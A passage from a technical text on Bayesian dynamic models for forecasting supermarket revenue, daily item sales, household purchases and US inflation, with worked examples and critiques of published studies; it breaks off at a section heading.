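|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 10.00 | −1.00 |
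| Prior variance | 0.0010 | 0.1000 |
| Weight in F_t | 1 | −0.2 |
| Gain | 0.133 | −2.67 |
| Correction (gain × 0.09) | +0.012 | −0.24 |
| Posterior mean | 10.012 | −1.24 |
| Posterior variance | 0.0009 | 0.0467 |

The larger price effect accounts for 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048 of the error, the higher level for 0.012, and noise for the remaining 0.03. These shares are proportional to the three parts of Q. A single promotion has more than halved the variance of the price effect.

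The update also makes the errors in the estimates of the level and the price effect correlated, with a covariance of 0.0027 and a correlation of 0.42. If the level was higher than estimated, less of the extra revenue came from the price cut. The following week's revenue can therefore change the estimated price effect even if the price is back to normal. With discount factors of 0.95 for the level and 0.97 for the price effect, revenue 3% above the forecast in that week would move the estimated price effect from −1.24 to −1.22.

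### How much a promotion teaches

Apart from this correlation, the model learns about a coefficient only when its predictor moves. The simplest case has one predictor and no other unknown quantity in the state. Carvalho, in *Time Series and Dynamic Models*, a set of lecture slides, discounts its coefficient in the same way as the rainfall level, which gives the precision

1/C_t = δ/C_{t-1} + x_t²/V.

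An observation adds information about the price effect in proportion to the square of the price predictor. A price cut half as deep adds a quarter as much information, and a week at the usual price adds none.

x_t should measure the departure from the usual price. If the model used the price itself and the price never changed, the weekly data would inform only the sum μ_t + β_tx, not its two parts separately. Yanchenko and colleagues found that prices were fairly stable in most categories, while the discount measures varied much more.

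The table shows how precisely the model estimates the price effect if the store repeats the 18% cut at regular intervals. The calculations use δ = 0.97 and V = 0.0025 and treat the level as known.

| Interval between price cuts | Effective number of past cuts remembered | Standard deviation of the price effect just before the next cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16.9 | 0.06 |
| 4 weeks | 8.7 | 0.09 |
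| 13 weeks | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| 52 weeks | 1.3 | 0.49 |

With one promotion a year, the estimate rests almost entirely on the latest one.

Yanchenko and colleagues chose their discount factors by fitting the models to the first year of data, and they used the same set of factors in every model. They do not report the values. The documentation of PyBATS, the Python package they used, recommends 0.95 to 1 in most cases and calls 0.9 very low for a regression effect. It says that 0.9 means the coefficient is expected to change by about 10% at each step, but the factor applies to the variance of the estimate, not to the coefficient itself.

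### When a predictor is silent

A week without a price cut is effectively a missing observation for the price effect, so discounting increases the effect's variance and no new information reduces it. Over 52 weeks without price cuts, the variance grows by a factor of 1/0.97⁵² = 4.9 with δ = 0.97, ignoring correlation with other states. The factor would be 1.7 with δ = 0.99 and 14 with δ = 0.95.

Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, analyse the same problem in engineering, where discounting is called forgetting. They show that while a predictor is zero, the variance of its coefficient grows geometrically and the estimate does not change. Engineers call this windup and avoid it by varying the predictors in enough different ways, a condition known as persistent excitation. A control engineer can inject a test signal to do this, but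 a grocer would have to change prices just to learn their effect.

In the worked example, the variance of the price effect would rise from 0.0467 to 0.227 over a year without price changes. The forecast for the next 18% price cut would then have a standard deviation of about 0.11 instead of 0.087. The model would also attribute 72% of the forecast error to the price effect instead of 53%, so one unusual week could badly distort the estimated effect.

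Predictors that always move together cause a less visible version of the problem. If the chain advertises every price cut in its leaflet, the data determine the combined effect of price cut and leaflet but not the effect of each. The variances of the separate effects keep growing. Forecasts stay precise while the two occur together, but become imprecise when the chain runs a price cut without the leaflet.

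Some growth in the variance is reasonable, since shoppers' response to prices may change in a year. But it should not compound from week to week. Several remedies exist:

- **Fix the evolution variance.** The forecaster computes W at the last price cut and adds the same amount each week, as in the long gas forecasts.
- **Discount only where information arrives.** Goel and colleagues apply the forgetting factor only to the combinations of coefficients that the latest predictors inform, and *SIFt-RLS* (2024) follows the same principle. With one predictor, this means dividing by δ only in promotion weeks. The drawback is that the model is as sure of the price effect after five silent years as after one week.
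- **Return to a recurring prior.** Korobilis and Montoya-Blandón (2023), in *Discussion of "Multivariate dynamic modeling for Bayesian forecasting of business revenue"*, recommend a method by Kulhavý and Zarrop that mixes past information with a prior supplied anew each week. For normal distributions, one such mixture gives the coefficient a precision of δ/C + (1 − δ)/C*, where C* is the variance of the recurring prior. The variance then cannot grow beyond C*, and the estimate moves slowly towards the prior mean.
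- **Add noise to the predictor.** Yanchenko and colleagues add a little random noise to predictors that stay constant for many weeks, and drop those that are negligible throughout. This stops the variance from growing without limit, but revenue does not respond to invented price changes, so the noise pulls the estimate towards zero.

The table shows each remedy applied to 52 silent weeks, starting from the posterior in the worked example and ignoring the correlation with the level. The recurring prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The artificial noise has standard deviation 0.02, a tenth of the price cut.

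| Treatment | Growth in variance | Standard deviation after 52 weeks | Price effect after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount every week | 4.9-fold | 0.48 | −1.24 |
| Fixed W | 2.6-fold | 0.35 | −1.24 |
| Discount only in promotion weeks | none | 0.22 | −1.24 |
| Recurring prior | 2.8-fold | 0.36 | −1.14 |
| Noise added to the predictor | 2.5-fold | 0.34 | −0.63 on average |

The added noise halves the estimated price effect, even though the variances look reasonable. With less noise, the estimate would shrink more slowly and the variance would have a higher upper limit. The fixed W and the recurring prior are safer, and the recurring prior is the better choice when the forecaster has a reasonable idea of a normal response to price.

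The drift can also be estimated. In the regression model of Cho and colleagues, each coefficient has its own shock variance, which changes over time and stays near zero unless the data show a change. This model requires simulation, and *Bayesian Time Varying Coefficient Model with Applications to Marketing Mix Modeling* (2021) notes that simulating a DLM takes a lot of computation when there are many predictors and time steps. This matters for 900 series updated weekly.

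### Planned promotions and predicted prices

A forecast for 12 weeks ahead needs the values of the predictors in that week. The chain sets its discounts several weeks in advance, so Yanchenko and colleagues treat the three promotion measures as known. The net price depends on which discounted items customers buy, so it must be forecast separately.

They forecast the net price with a separate DLM, whose predictors are the planned discounts and the price before discounts. The median of that forecast then enters the revenue model as if it were the true value. This plug-in method is fast, but it leaves out part of the uncertainty. Lavine, Cron and West (2020), in *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models*, give the full variance. If the predictor has forecast mean b and variance B, and its coefficient has mean a and variance R, the product of the two contributes

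b²R + a²B + RB

to the forecast variance, provided that the predictor and the coefficient are independent. The plug-in method keeps only the first term.

In the worked example, b²R is 0.0040. If the price is stable and its forecast has a standard deviation of 3%, the other two terms add 0.0010, and the forecast interval for revenue should be 6% wider. If the price is volatile and the standard deviation is 10%, they add 0.0110, and the interval should be 57% wider.

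Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Discussions of "Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue"*, point out that chance affects how stores carry out a planned promotion, and that retailers know little about how customers perceive it. This is less of a problem for forecasting because a coefficient fitted to planned promotions already measures the average result of a plan, including the ways stores usually depart from it.

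Other predictors are harder to use. Korobilis and Montoya-Blandón suggest regional household income, which is usually not available weekly. A DLM can include a monthly figure by treating the weeks in between as missing, but the forecaster would still need to predict income 12 weeks ahead.

### Sharing promotion effects across store groups

A small store group has noisy revenue, so its own data give a poor estimate of how its customers respond to a discount. All nine groups run similar promotions at similar times, which suggests pooling information across them. Yanchenko and colleagues do this with a multi-scale model, a method that Berry and West developed for daily sales counts.

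The model works in three steps for each category:

1. A DLM for total revenue across the nine store groups estimates the effect of the average discounts.
2. The current posterior means of these effects, m_t, become fixed numbers.
3. The model for each store group uses the group's own promotion measures multiplied by m_t as its predictors.

Suppose the regional effect of temporary price cuts is 0.8 and a store group has 25% of its items on discount. The predictor is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. A coefficient of 1 means the group responds as strongly as the region, and 0.5 means half as strongly. Each coefficient can still drift over time. Once the regional effects are available, the models run separately, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of series. As with the net price, the plug-in value m_t ignores the uncertainty about the regional effect. Yanchenko and colleagues judged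 the practical impact modest.

They tested the models on the second year, making new forecasts each week. The baseline was a separate DLM for each series with a trend, a yearly wave and its own promotion measures. The table gives the share of the 900 series for which each addition to the baseline lowered the average MAPE.

| Addition to the baseline | Better 1 week ahead | Better 12 weeks ahead |
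|---|---|---|
| Net price | 31% | 28% |
| Shared promotion effects | 62% | 45% |
| Both | 52% | 37% |

At 12 weeks, sharing helped only 45% of the series. Adding a little noise to the forecasts would also lower the error of some series by luck, so this is weak evidence for sharing as a general rule. Yanchenko and colleagues propose using the shared model only for the series where it did better and the separate model for the rest. That is sensible, but they chose those series using the same year of data that they used for scoring, so the gains may be overstated.

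Yanchenko and colleagues observe that wherever sharing helped at 12 weeks, it also helped at one week, so about 17% of the series must have gained only at one week. For those series, choosing the model by its one-step score would have given a worse forecast at 12 weeks, the horizon the chain cares about.

Including the net price improved forecasts only a little even one week ahead, so the difficulty of predicting it 12 weeks ahead is probably not the main reason for its poor results. Most of the variation in net price comes from discounting, which the promotion measures already capture.

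### Categories where sharing did not help

Results for individual categories show when the regional effect is useful:

- **Sugars and sweeteners** gained in large and small store groups alike. For about ten weeks the regional discount effect was negative, which lowered the forecasts and brought them closer to actual revenue.
- **Broth and dry soup** gained only in the smaller store groups. In the larger ones, the shared model forecast too little revenue for about ten weeks.
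- **Baked sweet goods** did not gain. The regional effect was close to zero until week 35, so the two models gave nearly the same forecasts. It then turned positive, and the shared model forecast too much revenue until about week 50.
- **Craft beer** is rarely discounted, so the promotion measures carry little information. The best results came from combining the shared effects with the net price, which had drifted for reasons other than discounts.

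Small groups generally gained most, as expected, because their own estimates are the noisiest. A large group already has a fairly precise estimate, and the regional effect can pull it in the wrong direction. In their reply, Yanchenko and colleagues support sharing only within blocks of similar store groups or products, and propose pooling across related categories for alcohol. The forecaster would have to choose the blocks, and different choices may forecast about equally well.

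None of the models could avoid errors around holidays. Two years of data include too few Christmases to estimate a Christmas effect, so Yanchenko and colleagues left out the weeks of Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year, which lowered the average MAPE by about 7 to 8%. The reduction shows how much the holidays contribute to the error, but the chain still needs forecasts for those weeks. Treating them as missing in the update at least protects the estimates for ordinary weeks, as when the Nile forecaster skips a faulty reading.

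The study compares DLMs only with other DLMs, so it does not show how good the forecasts are in absolute terms. Korobilis and Montoya-Blandón note that in many hard forecasting problems, elaborate models fail to beat a naive forecast. The aggregate results also use only MAPE, which does not test the forecast intervals.

The choice of MAPE affects the forecasts, because Yanchenko and colleagues issue the point forecast that minimizes the expected absolute percentage error. If log revenue is normal with mean f and variance Q, that forecast is exp(f − Q), whereas the median is exp(f) and the mean is exp(f + Q/2). When Q = 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%), this forecast is about 6% below the mean. Summing these forecasts over 900 series would understate the chain's total revenue, so a budget should use the means.

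### Why a changing coefficient is not a causal effect

The chain also wants to know how revenue would change if it changed its discounts. A regression coefficient instead measures how revenue differs between weeks with and without a promotion, given the other terms in the model. These two quantities are the same only if the chain's timing of promotions is unrelated to anything else that affects revenue.

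Suppose a promotion adds 0.20 to log revenue, and the chain tends to schedule promotions in weeks when demand would have been 0.10 higher anyway, for reasons missing from the model. The coefficient will settle near 0.30, and forecasts for future promotions will be right as long as the chain keeps scheduling them this way. If it moves its promotions to weeks when demand is 0.10 lower than usual, the coefficient will drift down to 0.10, although customers respond as before. The drift helps the forecasts recover, but someone reading the coefficient as the effect of promotions would wrongly conclude that promotions had become less effective.

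A discount may raise revenue in one category but draw customers away from another, so that the chain's total revenue barely changes. Yanchenko and colleagues looked for such links among 40 categories by correlating the 12-week forecast errors in one category with the price cuts in another. Forecast errors are better for this than raw revenue, because revenue and discounts can move together for seasonal reasons. For example, hot chocolate sells well in winter, when ice cream has fewer discounts, so a correlation with raw revenue would suggest a link between the two.

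They singled out cold cereal and organic milk. Milk revenue tended to exceed the forecast when more cereal was on discount, and adding the cereal discounts to the milk model lowered the 12-week MAPE in six of the nine store groups and left it about the same in the other three. The link is plausible, but they chose this pair from 1,560 ordered pairs of categories and measured the improvement in the same year as the correlation. Even if the link holds up in new data, it could reflect promotions of both products at the same time.

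In their reply, Yanchenko and colleagues call causality a major issue that their study did not directly address. The same group addresses it in *Multivariate Bayesian dynamic modeling for causal prediction* (2023), using a supermarket promotions experiment. The method builds on synthetic controls, which use untreated series to predict what the treated series would have done without the intervention. The difference between actual revenue and that prediction estimates the promotion's effect, which the DLM allows to change over time.

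## Daily sales of single supermarket items: counts, zeros and two-week forecasts

A product category's weekly revenue is large, and its logarithm is roughly normal. But a store orders stock one product at a time, and a single kind of spaghetti may sell nine packets one day and none the next. Berry and West forecast sales of individual products, using data on 179 pasta products in one American store over 2,192 days from July 2009. The store needs forecasts for each of the next 14 days, revised daily. They examine six of the products closely.

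| Item | Mean daily sales | Variance | Days without a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.8 | 52.3% |
| B | 9.6 | 30.2 | 1.6% |
| C | 9.5 | 27.4 | 1.2% |
| D | 3.2 | 9.6 | 15.2% |
| E | 2.4 | 5.5 | 19.2% |
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90.7% |

### Why normal errors fail for small counts

A normal distribution with the mean and variance of item A puts 25% of its probability below zero. Rounded to whole numbers, it predicts no sales on 23% of days, but the true share is 52%. Taking logarithms worked for gas and revenue, but it doesn't work here because zero has no logarithm. In the ordinary DLM, the noise variance also doesn't depend on the level, but items that sell more also vary more.

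The Poisson distribution suits counts better. It describes the number of events in a period when they occur independently at a steady rate, and its variance equals its mean. But each item in the table has a variance two to three times its mean. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 9.6, a day without sales would occur less than once in 10,000 days, but item B had about six such days a year.

Part of this mismatch comes from pooling ordinary days with weekends and promotions. A Poisson model whose mean varies with the price and the day of the week will explain some of the extra variance, but explaining the rest requires additions to the model.

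### One update of a Poisson model

A dynamic generalized linear model (DGLM) keeps the evolution equation of the DLM and replaces the normal observation with another distribution. For a Poisson count with mean M_t, the model is

Y_t ~ Poisson(M_t), with log M_t = λ_t = F_t'θ_t.

The logarithmic link function connects the mean to the linear predictor λ_t. It keeps the mean positive and makes the effects of price and weekday proportional, as in the revenue model.

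Bayes' rule no longer gives a simple posterior for the state. The DGLM instead updates the single number λ_t almost exactly, then uses the change to update the state. It tracks only the state's mean and variance and assumes no particular distribution.

Suppose an item usually sells about 3 units a day, so its level on the log scale has mean 1.10, with variance 0.06. The coefficient on the logarithm of the relative price has mean −2.0 and variance 1.0, and its error is uncorrelated with the level's. Today the price is 18% below usual, so the predictor is −0.2.

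1. **Prior for the linear predictor.** Its mean is f = 1.10 + (−0.2)(−2.0) = 1.50, and its variance is q = 0.06 + 0.2² × 1.0 = 0.10.
2. **Matching to a gamma distribution.** A gamma prior for a Poisson mean gives a gamma posterior, a property called conjugacy. The model picks the shape α and rate β that give log M_t the right mean and variance: ψ(α) − log β = f and ψ'(α) = q. Here ψ is the digamma function, close to log α − 1/(2α), and ψ' is its derivative. The solution is α = 10.49 and β = 2.23.
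3. **Forecast.** Averaging the Poisson distribution over the gamma gives a negative binomial distribution with mean α/β = 4.70 and variance α/β + α/β² = 6.81. The chance of no sales is 2%.
4. **Observation.** The store sells 8 units. The gamma parameters become α + 8 = 18.49 and β + 1 = 3.23.
5. **Back to the log scale.** The linear predictor now has mean g = ψ(18.49) − log 3.23 = 1.72 and variance p = ψ'(18.49) = 0.056.
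6. **Update of the state.** The gain is A = RF/q, or 0.6 for the level and −2.0 for the price effect. The new mean is a + A(g − f), and the new variance is R − AA'(q − p).

Step 6 is called linear Bayes because it uses the best linear estimate of the state given λ_t. With normal data, the whole procedure reduces to the Kalman filter.

The table shows the result for three possible sales figures.

| | 0 units sold | 4 units sold | 8 units sold |
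|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear predictor, g | 1.13 | 1.47 | 1.72 |
| Variance of linear predictor, p | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| New level (was 1.10) | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| New price effect (was −2.0) | −1.26 | −1.93 | −2.43 |

The posterior variance depends on the count, unlike in a DLM with known variances, and a day without sales doesn't reduce it at all. A zero lowers the estimate, but it is about as likely under a mean of 0.1 as under a mean of 0.01, and these are far apart on the log scale.

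### Separate models for whether an item sells and how much

Berry and West handle excess zeros with a dynamic count mixture model, which joins two DGLMs. A yes/no model gives the probability π_t that the item sells on day t. If it does, sales are 1 + x_t, where x_t follows a Poisson model. Adding one ensures that a day with a sale has at least one unit sold.

The yes/no model uses the logit link, log[π_t/(1 − π_t)] = λ_t, with a beta distribution in place of the gamma. The beta parameters satisfy ψ(α) − ψ(β) = f and ψ'(α) + ψ'(β) = q, and the forecast probability of a sale is α/(α + β). Each part has its own state vector, so a price cut can affect the chance of a sale and the number of units differently.

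The Poisson part is updated only on days with a sale and treats the others as missing. This suits item B, which may have no sales on a day because the shelf is empty. But a rarely sold item provides little information about quantities. With the Poisson discount factor of 0.99 per day that Berry and West use, the model has an effective memory of 100 days for an item that sells every day. Item F sells about one day in eleven, so the memory covers only about ten of its selling days.

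For item A, even a mixture with constant parameters matches the observed share of zeros. Its variance is 1.3, compared with 0.9 for a plain Poisson model and 1.8 in the data.

Berry and West fitted the model to items A and B with a level, the log price and a full weekly pattern in each part. After the model had learned from a year of data, they forecast sales 1 to 14 days ahead on every day of the following year. For item A, the 50% intervals for one day ahead contained 57% of outcomes. Some excess is unavoidable with small counts. If zero alone has a probability of 52%, any interval that includes it has a probability of at least 52%. The predicted chances of a sale, between 30% and 80%, agreed well with how often item A sold. For item B, the intervals contained too few outcomes at every horizon because the model missed occasional days with very high sales.

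### Extra variation from day to day

To widen the forecasts for items like B, Berry and West add a random effect ζ_t to the linear predictor of the Poisson part. It has mean zero, is independent from day to day, and represents whatever made that day unusual. If the linear predictor has variance q without the random effect, a discount factor ρ sets the effect's variance to q(1 − ρ)/ρ, which raises the total variance to q/ρ.

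The forecast variance is then approximately

e^f(1 + e^f q/ρ).

The first term is the Poisson variance. The second is the extra variation, which is scaled by 1/ρ and matters most when expected sales are high. Under the same approximation the forecast mean does not change, but the approximation requires a small q/ρ. In the worked example, ρ = 0.2 raises the variance of the linear predictor from 0.10 to 0.50. When the matching equations are solved exactly, the forecast variance grows from 6.8 to 18.2 and the mean from 4.7 to 5.6, so the random effect can also raise the forecast mean.

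The random effect also makes the estimates less sensitive to unusual days. With ρ = 0.2, four fifths of the shift in the linear predictor goes to ζ_t, which does not affect the next day. After sales of 8 units, the level rises by 0.05 instead of 0.13.

Berry and West used the first year of data to choose ρ = 0.2 for item B, and coverage in the second year was close to the stated probabilities. The main weakness is that the variance of ζ_t shrinks as the model learns, even if daily sales remain just as erratic. The discounted evolution variance in the rainfall case has the same problem. A forecaster therefore has to tune ρ for each item.

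### Simulating two weeks of sales

Separate forecasts for each of the next 14 days do not give the distribution of their total, because the days are not independent. If the estimated level is too low today, it is probably too low for the whole fortnight. Berry and West therefore simulate complete paths:

1. Compute tomorrow's forecast distribution, draw whether the item sells and, if it does, how many units.
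2. Treat the drawn value as a real observation and update the state.
3. Move the state forward one day and repeat until day 14.

Every day they simulate 5,000 possible fortnights of sales. The chance of running out by day 10 is the share of simulations in which cumulative sales exceed the stock by then. The same simulations give the distribution of total sales or of the number of days without a sale.

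If the price cut in the worked example lasts 14 days and the item's mean stays the same throughout, expected total sales are 66 units. Because all 14 days share the same uncertain mean, the total has a standard deviation of about 22, and the store needs about 106 units to cover demand with 95% probability. If the daily forecasts were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10 and about 83 units would be enough. Under the shared mean, a store with 83 units would run out about one time in five.

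How much to order depends on the costs. If a missed sale costs four times as much as an unsold unit, the best order is the 80% quantile of total sales.

The data record sales rather than demand. When a shelf is empty, the data do not include customers who wanted the item, and the model has no term for the stock on the shelf. If an item often runs out, its forecasts will be too low.

### Taking the weekly pattern from total sales

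Supermarkets get more shoppers on some days of the week than others, and this affects sales of nearly every item. For a slow seller, noise hides the pattern. A full weekly cycle also needs six coefficients in each of the mixture model's two parts, or twelve per item.

Berry and West estimate the weekly pattern from the total sales of all spaghetti in the store. The total is large enough for an ordinary DLM on the log scale, with a local linear trend, the average price, a weekly pattern and two yearly waves. The current weekday effect φ_t from this DLM becomes a predictor in the models for the 17 individual spaghetti items. Each item then needs only one weekly coefficient in each part of its model. If φ is 0.30 on a Saturday, an item's Poisson mean is 35% above normal with a coefficient of 1 and 16% above normal with a coefficient of 0.5.

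Berry and West draw many values of φ_t from the aggregate model and update each item's model once per draw. They then average the results, weighting each draw by how probable it made the item's actual sales. The item forecasts therefore include the uncertainty about the weekly pattern. The revenue study in the previous section also passed regional effects down to store groups, but as fixed numbers.

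They tested this on a short record of 200 days, learning from the first 100 and forecasting from each of the last 100. The table shows how much the shared pattern reduced the error relative to separate weekly patterns, averaged over the 14 horizons. The scaled squared error divides each squared error by the square of the item's mean sales so far. The ranked probability score is the count-data version of the continuous score used for the sunspot series.

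| Item | Scaled squared error | Mean absolute deviation | Ranked probability score | Horizons where the ranked probability score improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (9.5 a day) | −6% | −2.8% | −7% | 14 of 14 |
| D (3.2 a day) | −6% | −4% | −7% | 12 of 14 |
| E (2.4 a day) | −3% | −1.2% | −11% | 14 of 14 |
| F (0.1 a day) | −4% | 0% | −3% | 10 of 14 |

For item C, the improvement in squared error grew with the horizon and reached 8 to 10% at 10 days and beyond. Item D improved most between 2 and 9 days ahead, and by 10 to 13 days the improvement had shrunk to between 1 and 5%. Item F's improvements came at scattered horizons, which suggests that chance played a part. Its mean absolute deviation was the same under both models because their median forecasts were always zero, so this measure is not useful for comparing models of such an item.

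The fast seller C gained about as much as D, although C's own weekly pattern should be easier to see. The short record probably helps explain this, since 100 days contain only about 14 of each weekday. Berry and West expect series with short histories, such as new products, to gain most. With years of data, a fast seller's gain could be much smaller.

Two features of the test weaken the evidence. For every item, measure and horizon, the reported result is for whichever of four values of ρ did best on the test days, which makes both models look better than they are. Results are also given for only four of the 17 items.

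The 2018 version of Berry and West's paper compares only their own models with each other, although later work from the same group cites this research and describes the count mixture model as competitive with a wide range of alternatives. Outside tests, such as Walmart's sales competition, are needed to judge whether these models beat exponential smoothing or machine learning.

### Customers and basket sizes

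An item's daily sales depend on how many customers buy it and how many units each one buys. Berry, Helman and West (2018), in *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series*, separate the two using till records that cover 762 days at one store, starting in June 2015. They study three kinds of spaghetti, which averaged 23, 20 and 5 transactions a day. Baskets containing the item held about 1.5 units of it on average, and about 99% held four or fewer.

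A count mixture model forecasts the number of transactions. A binary cascade then splits them by size. Of n_0 transactions, n_1 contain more than one unit, n_2 of those contain more than two, and so on up to four. At each stage,

n_r ~ Binomial(n_{r−1}, π_r),

where π_r is the probability that a basket with at least r units contains more than r. Each π_r has its own yes/no DGLM, with a slowly drifting level and a promotion effect.

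If 20 baskets hold at least one unit, 6 at least two, 2 at least three, 1 at least four and none five or more, then 14 baskets hold exactly one unit, four hold two, one holds three and one holds four, for a total of 29 units. The cascade calculates the probability of a rare large purchase by multiplying the conditional probabilities of more common events, so the model never has to estimate the small probability directly. For example, if the probabilities of exceeding one, two, three and four units, each given that the basket reached that number, are 0.30, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.25, then 1.1% of baskets would hold more than four units.

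A few customers buy far more than four units. The forecaster can sample the sizes of these baskets from past ones, but then the forecast can't include a size that hasn't occurred before. Another option is to leave the size distribution unspecified and forecast only the probability of such a basket. This gives bounds on the median and other quantiles but not on the mean, because one bulk order could be arbitrarily large.

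Compared with a count mixture model applied directly to sales, the cascade with a shared weekly pattern had a mean absolute deviation 1.4%, 2.6% and 1.6% lower for the three items, and a MAPE 3.4%, 4.3% and 1.6% lower. The mixture model had no shared weekly pattern, so these gains combine the effects of the cascade and the shared pattern. Without the shared pattern, the cascade matched the mixture model's mean absolute deviation for the two faster sellers and did worse for the slowest, so the improvement on that measure seems to come mainly from sharing the weekly pattern. The cascade alone still improved MAPE for the two faster sellers.

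Modelling baskets may do more to improve the spread of the forecasts. Without a random effect (ρ = 1), coverage was close to the stated probabilities. One day ahead, 65% intervals contained about 60% of outcomes for the fastest seller and about 71% for the slowest. Coverage for item B in the earlier study came this close only with a strong random effect, though the items and years differ.

The forecasts made on 25 April 2017 show how errors persist from day to day. For the three items, the 50% intervals contained actual sales on only 2, 4 and 5 of the next 14 days, mostly because the forecasts were too high. The 90% intervals contained them on 13, 13 and 14 days. Several misses in a row are expected when the daily forecasts depend on the same uncertain level.

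Berry's talk slides, *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling and Forecasting of Count Time Series*, report forecast errors across many items. Total absolute error was roughly 70 to 75% of total sales for slow sellers, around 45% for medium ones and just under 30% for fast ones. Even a good model therefore misses a slow item's daily sales by a large share, and the useful forecast for such an item is the probability distribution of its daily sales.

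### Forecasts for single households

Shops also want to know which customers would respond to a discount. In *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*, Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021) use 112 weeks of purchases by more than 500,000 households. They test their models on three groups of 2,000 households with high, moderate and low spending. The average household in these groups visited the store in 96%, 94% and 84% of weeks, respectively, but bought any particular item in only a few of them.

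The model follows the shopping trip from general to specific:

1. Does the household visit the store this week?
2. How much does it spend in total?
3. How much does it spend in the item's category, for example soft drinks?
4. How much does it spend in the sub-category, for example diet soft drinks?
5. How many units of the item does it buy?

A yes/no DGLM models whether a visit happens, and a normal DLM models the logarithm of total spending. Spending in a category or sub-category may be zero, so those steps combine both models. A count mixture model gives the number of units. As in the cascade, this sequence breaks a rare purchase into more common events. Spending at each step is also a predictor for the next.

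When the item model used this week's spending in the sub-category instead of the spending at the last visit, the median household's mean absolute deviation fell from 1.46 to 1.00 units among high spenders and from 1.11 to 0.78 among low spenders. However, the test used the actual spending for this week, which a real forecaster would have to predict. These figures therefore show how much the item model could gain from perfect forecasts at the steps above it.

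A comparison that used only past spending and discounts is closer to practice. Among low spenders, the chain had a lower median error score than a model that forecast the item directly. The score fell from 0.60 to 0.50 for one item, from 0.62 to 0.37 for a second and from 0.87 to 0.52 for a third. The comparison still favored the chain, because its item model conditions on the household buying something in the sub-category that week. Yanchenko and colleagues report that the full chain beat the plain count mixture model in nearly all their examples.

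Discounts are harder to measure for a household than for a store. Coupons differ between households, and the data do not record the discount offered to a household that did not buy, so the model has to fill it in. Using the average discount across the group instead of the household's own reduced the median absolute deviation from 1.06 to 0.97 units among high spenders, and from 0.82 to 0.78 among low spenders.

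Yanchenko and colleagues identify price-sensitive households by fitting the item model with and without the discount and looking for households whose forecasts improve when it is included. Among 2,000 households, some forecasts will improve by chance. The six items also came from those with the largest share of price-sensitive households, so the method may find fewer candidates for other items. If the chain already sends coupons to households that are about to buy, the discount coefficient will overstate a coupon's effect, as with promotions in the revenue model. A trial with randomly assigned coupons would measure the effect without this bias.

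### What the design saves in computing

A conventional model would estimate all the items and their shared patterns together by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method that, as in the Nile case, normally has to start again whenever new data arrive. The models here need only the quick update shown above. As in the revenue study, each item's model can run separately once the shared effect is available, so many processors can divide the work.

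The simulated weekday effect still adds computation, because each item needs a separate update for every draw. The slowest step is solving for the gamma or beta parameters. Lavine and colleagues replace the draws with the mean and variance of the shared effect, using the revenue case's formula for an uncertain predictor. They also look up the gamma and beta parameters in a precomputed table.

A faster way to simulate 14-day sales paths avoids updating the state after every simulated day. It first computes the means and covariance matrix of the linear predictors for all 14 days and draws 14 correlated normal values. It converts each value to its percentile and uses the gamma value at that percentile as the day's Poisson mean. This construction, called a copula, leaves each day's forecast distribution unchanged and adds the dependence between days. In one example, simulating 100,000 paths took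 2.15 seconds instead of 292, and the distribution of the two-week total was practically the same.

They also timed the methods on two soft drinks over six months of daily updates, with forecasts up to seven days ahead. Each method used only 200 simulated values, fewer than a store would want.

| Method | Updating (seconds) | Simulating paths (seconds) | Implied time for 10,000 items, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
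| Simulated shared effect | 1,057.1 | 1,823.4 | 22 hours |
| Simulated shared effect, with table | 202.6 | 309.7 | 4 hours |
| Mean and variance of shared effect, with copula | 1.3 | 12.6 | 6 minutes |

The last column extrapolates the timings to a large store on the same computer. Forecast accuracy was nearly identical with and without the copula.

Isaac Lavine and Andrew Cron, two of the paper's three researchers, also wrote PyBATS, the Python package used in the revenue study. Yanchenko and colleagues built their household models in PyBATS too, and extended it to handle spending that is often zero.

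## US inflation: many predictors, several models and different horizons

Quarterly US inflation data provide only four observations a year, compared with hundreds for a supermarket item, and the relations behind inflation have changed more than once since 1960. Inflation was volatile in the 1970s and became much steadier after the mid-1980s. A forecaster therefore has to learn changing coefficients and a changing noise level from few observations.

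Many inflation models start from the Phillips curve, in which inflation depends on unemployment and past inflation. Economists have added many other predictors. Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, consider 14 predictors over the 196 quarters from 1960 to 2008, including unemployment, housing starts, the three-month Treasury bill rate, money growth and a survey of expected inflation. They forecast inflation in two price indices, the GDP deflator, which covers everything the economy produces, and the deflator for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Each predictor can be in or out of the regression, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible models, and the best one may differ between decades.

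The models forecast average inflation over the next one, four or eight quarters, with separate regressions for each horizon. A four-quarter regression relates inflation over a year to predictors known at the start of that year. This direct method doesn't need future values of the predictors, whereas the supermarket chain had to forecast its net price.

### Forgetting factors and the cost of many coefficients

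Each regression has an intercept, two lags of inflation and its chosen predictors, and all coefficients follow random walks. Economists call the discount factor δ a forgetting factor. Koop and Korobilis consider 0.95 to 0.99 the sensible range for quarterly data. An observation from five years ago counts about 80% as much as the latest one when δ = 0.99, and about 35% as much when δ = 0.95.

A regression with all 14 predictors has 17 coefficients, and letting them all drift increases the forecast variance. By the determinant argument from the gas case, the long-run geometric mean of the one-step forecast variance is V/δ^p, where p is the number of coefficients.

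| Coefficients | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (two predictors) | 1.05V | 1.29V |
| 17 (all 14 predictors) | 1.19V | 2.39V |

A forecaster who wants fast adaptation thus has a strong reason to use few predictors, but doesn't know in advance which ones to keep.

### Averaging models whose probabilities fade

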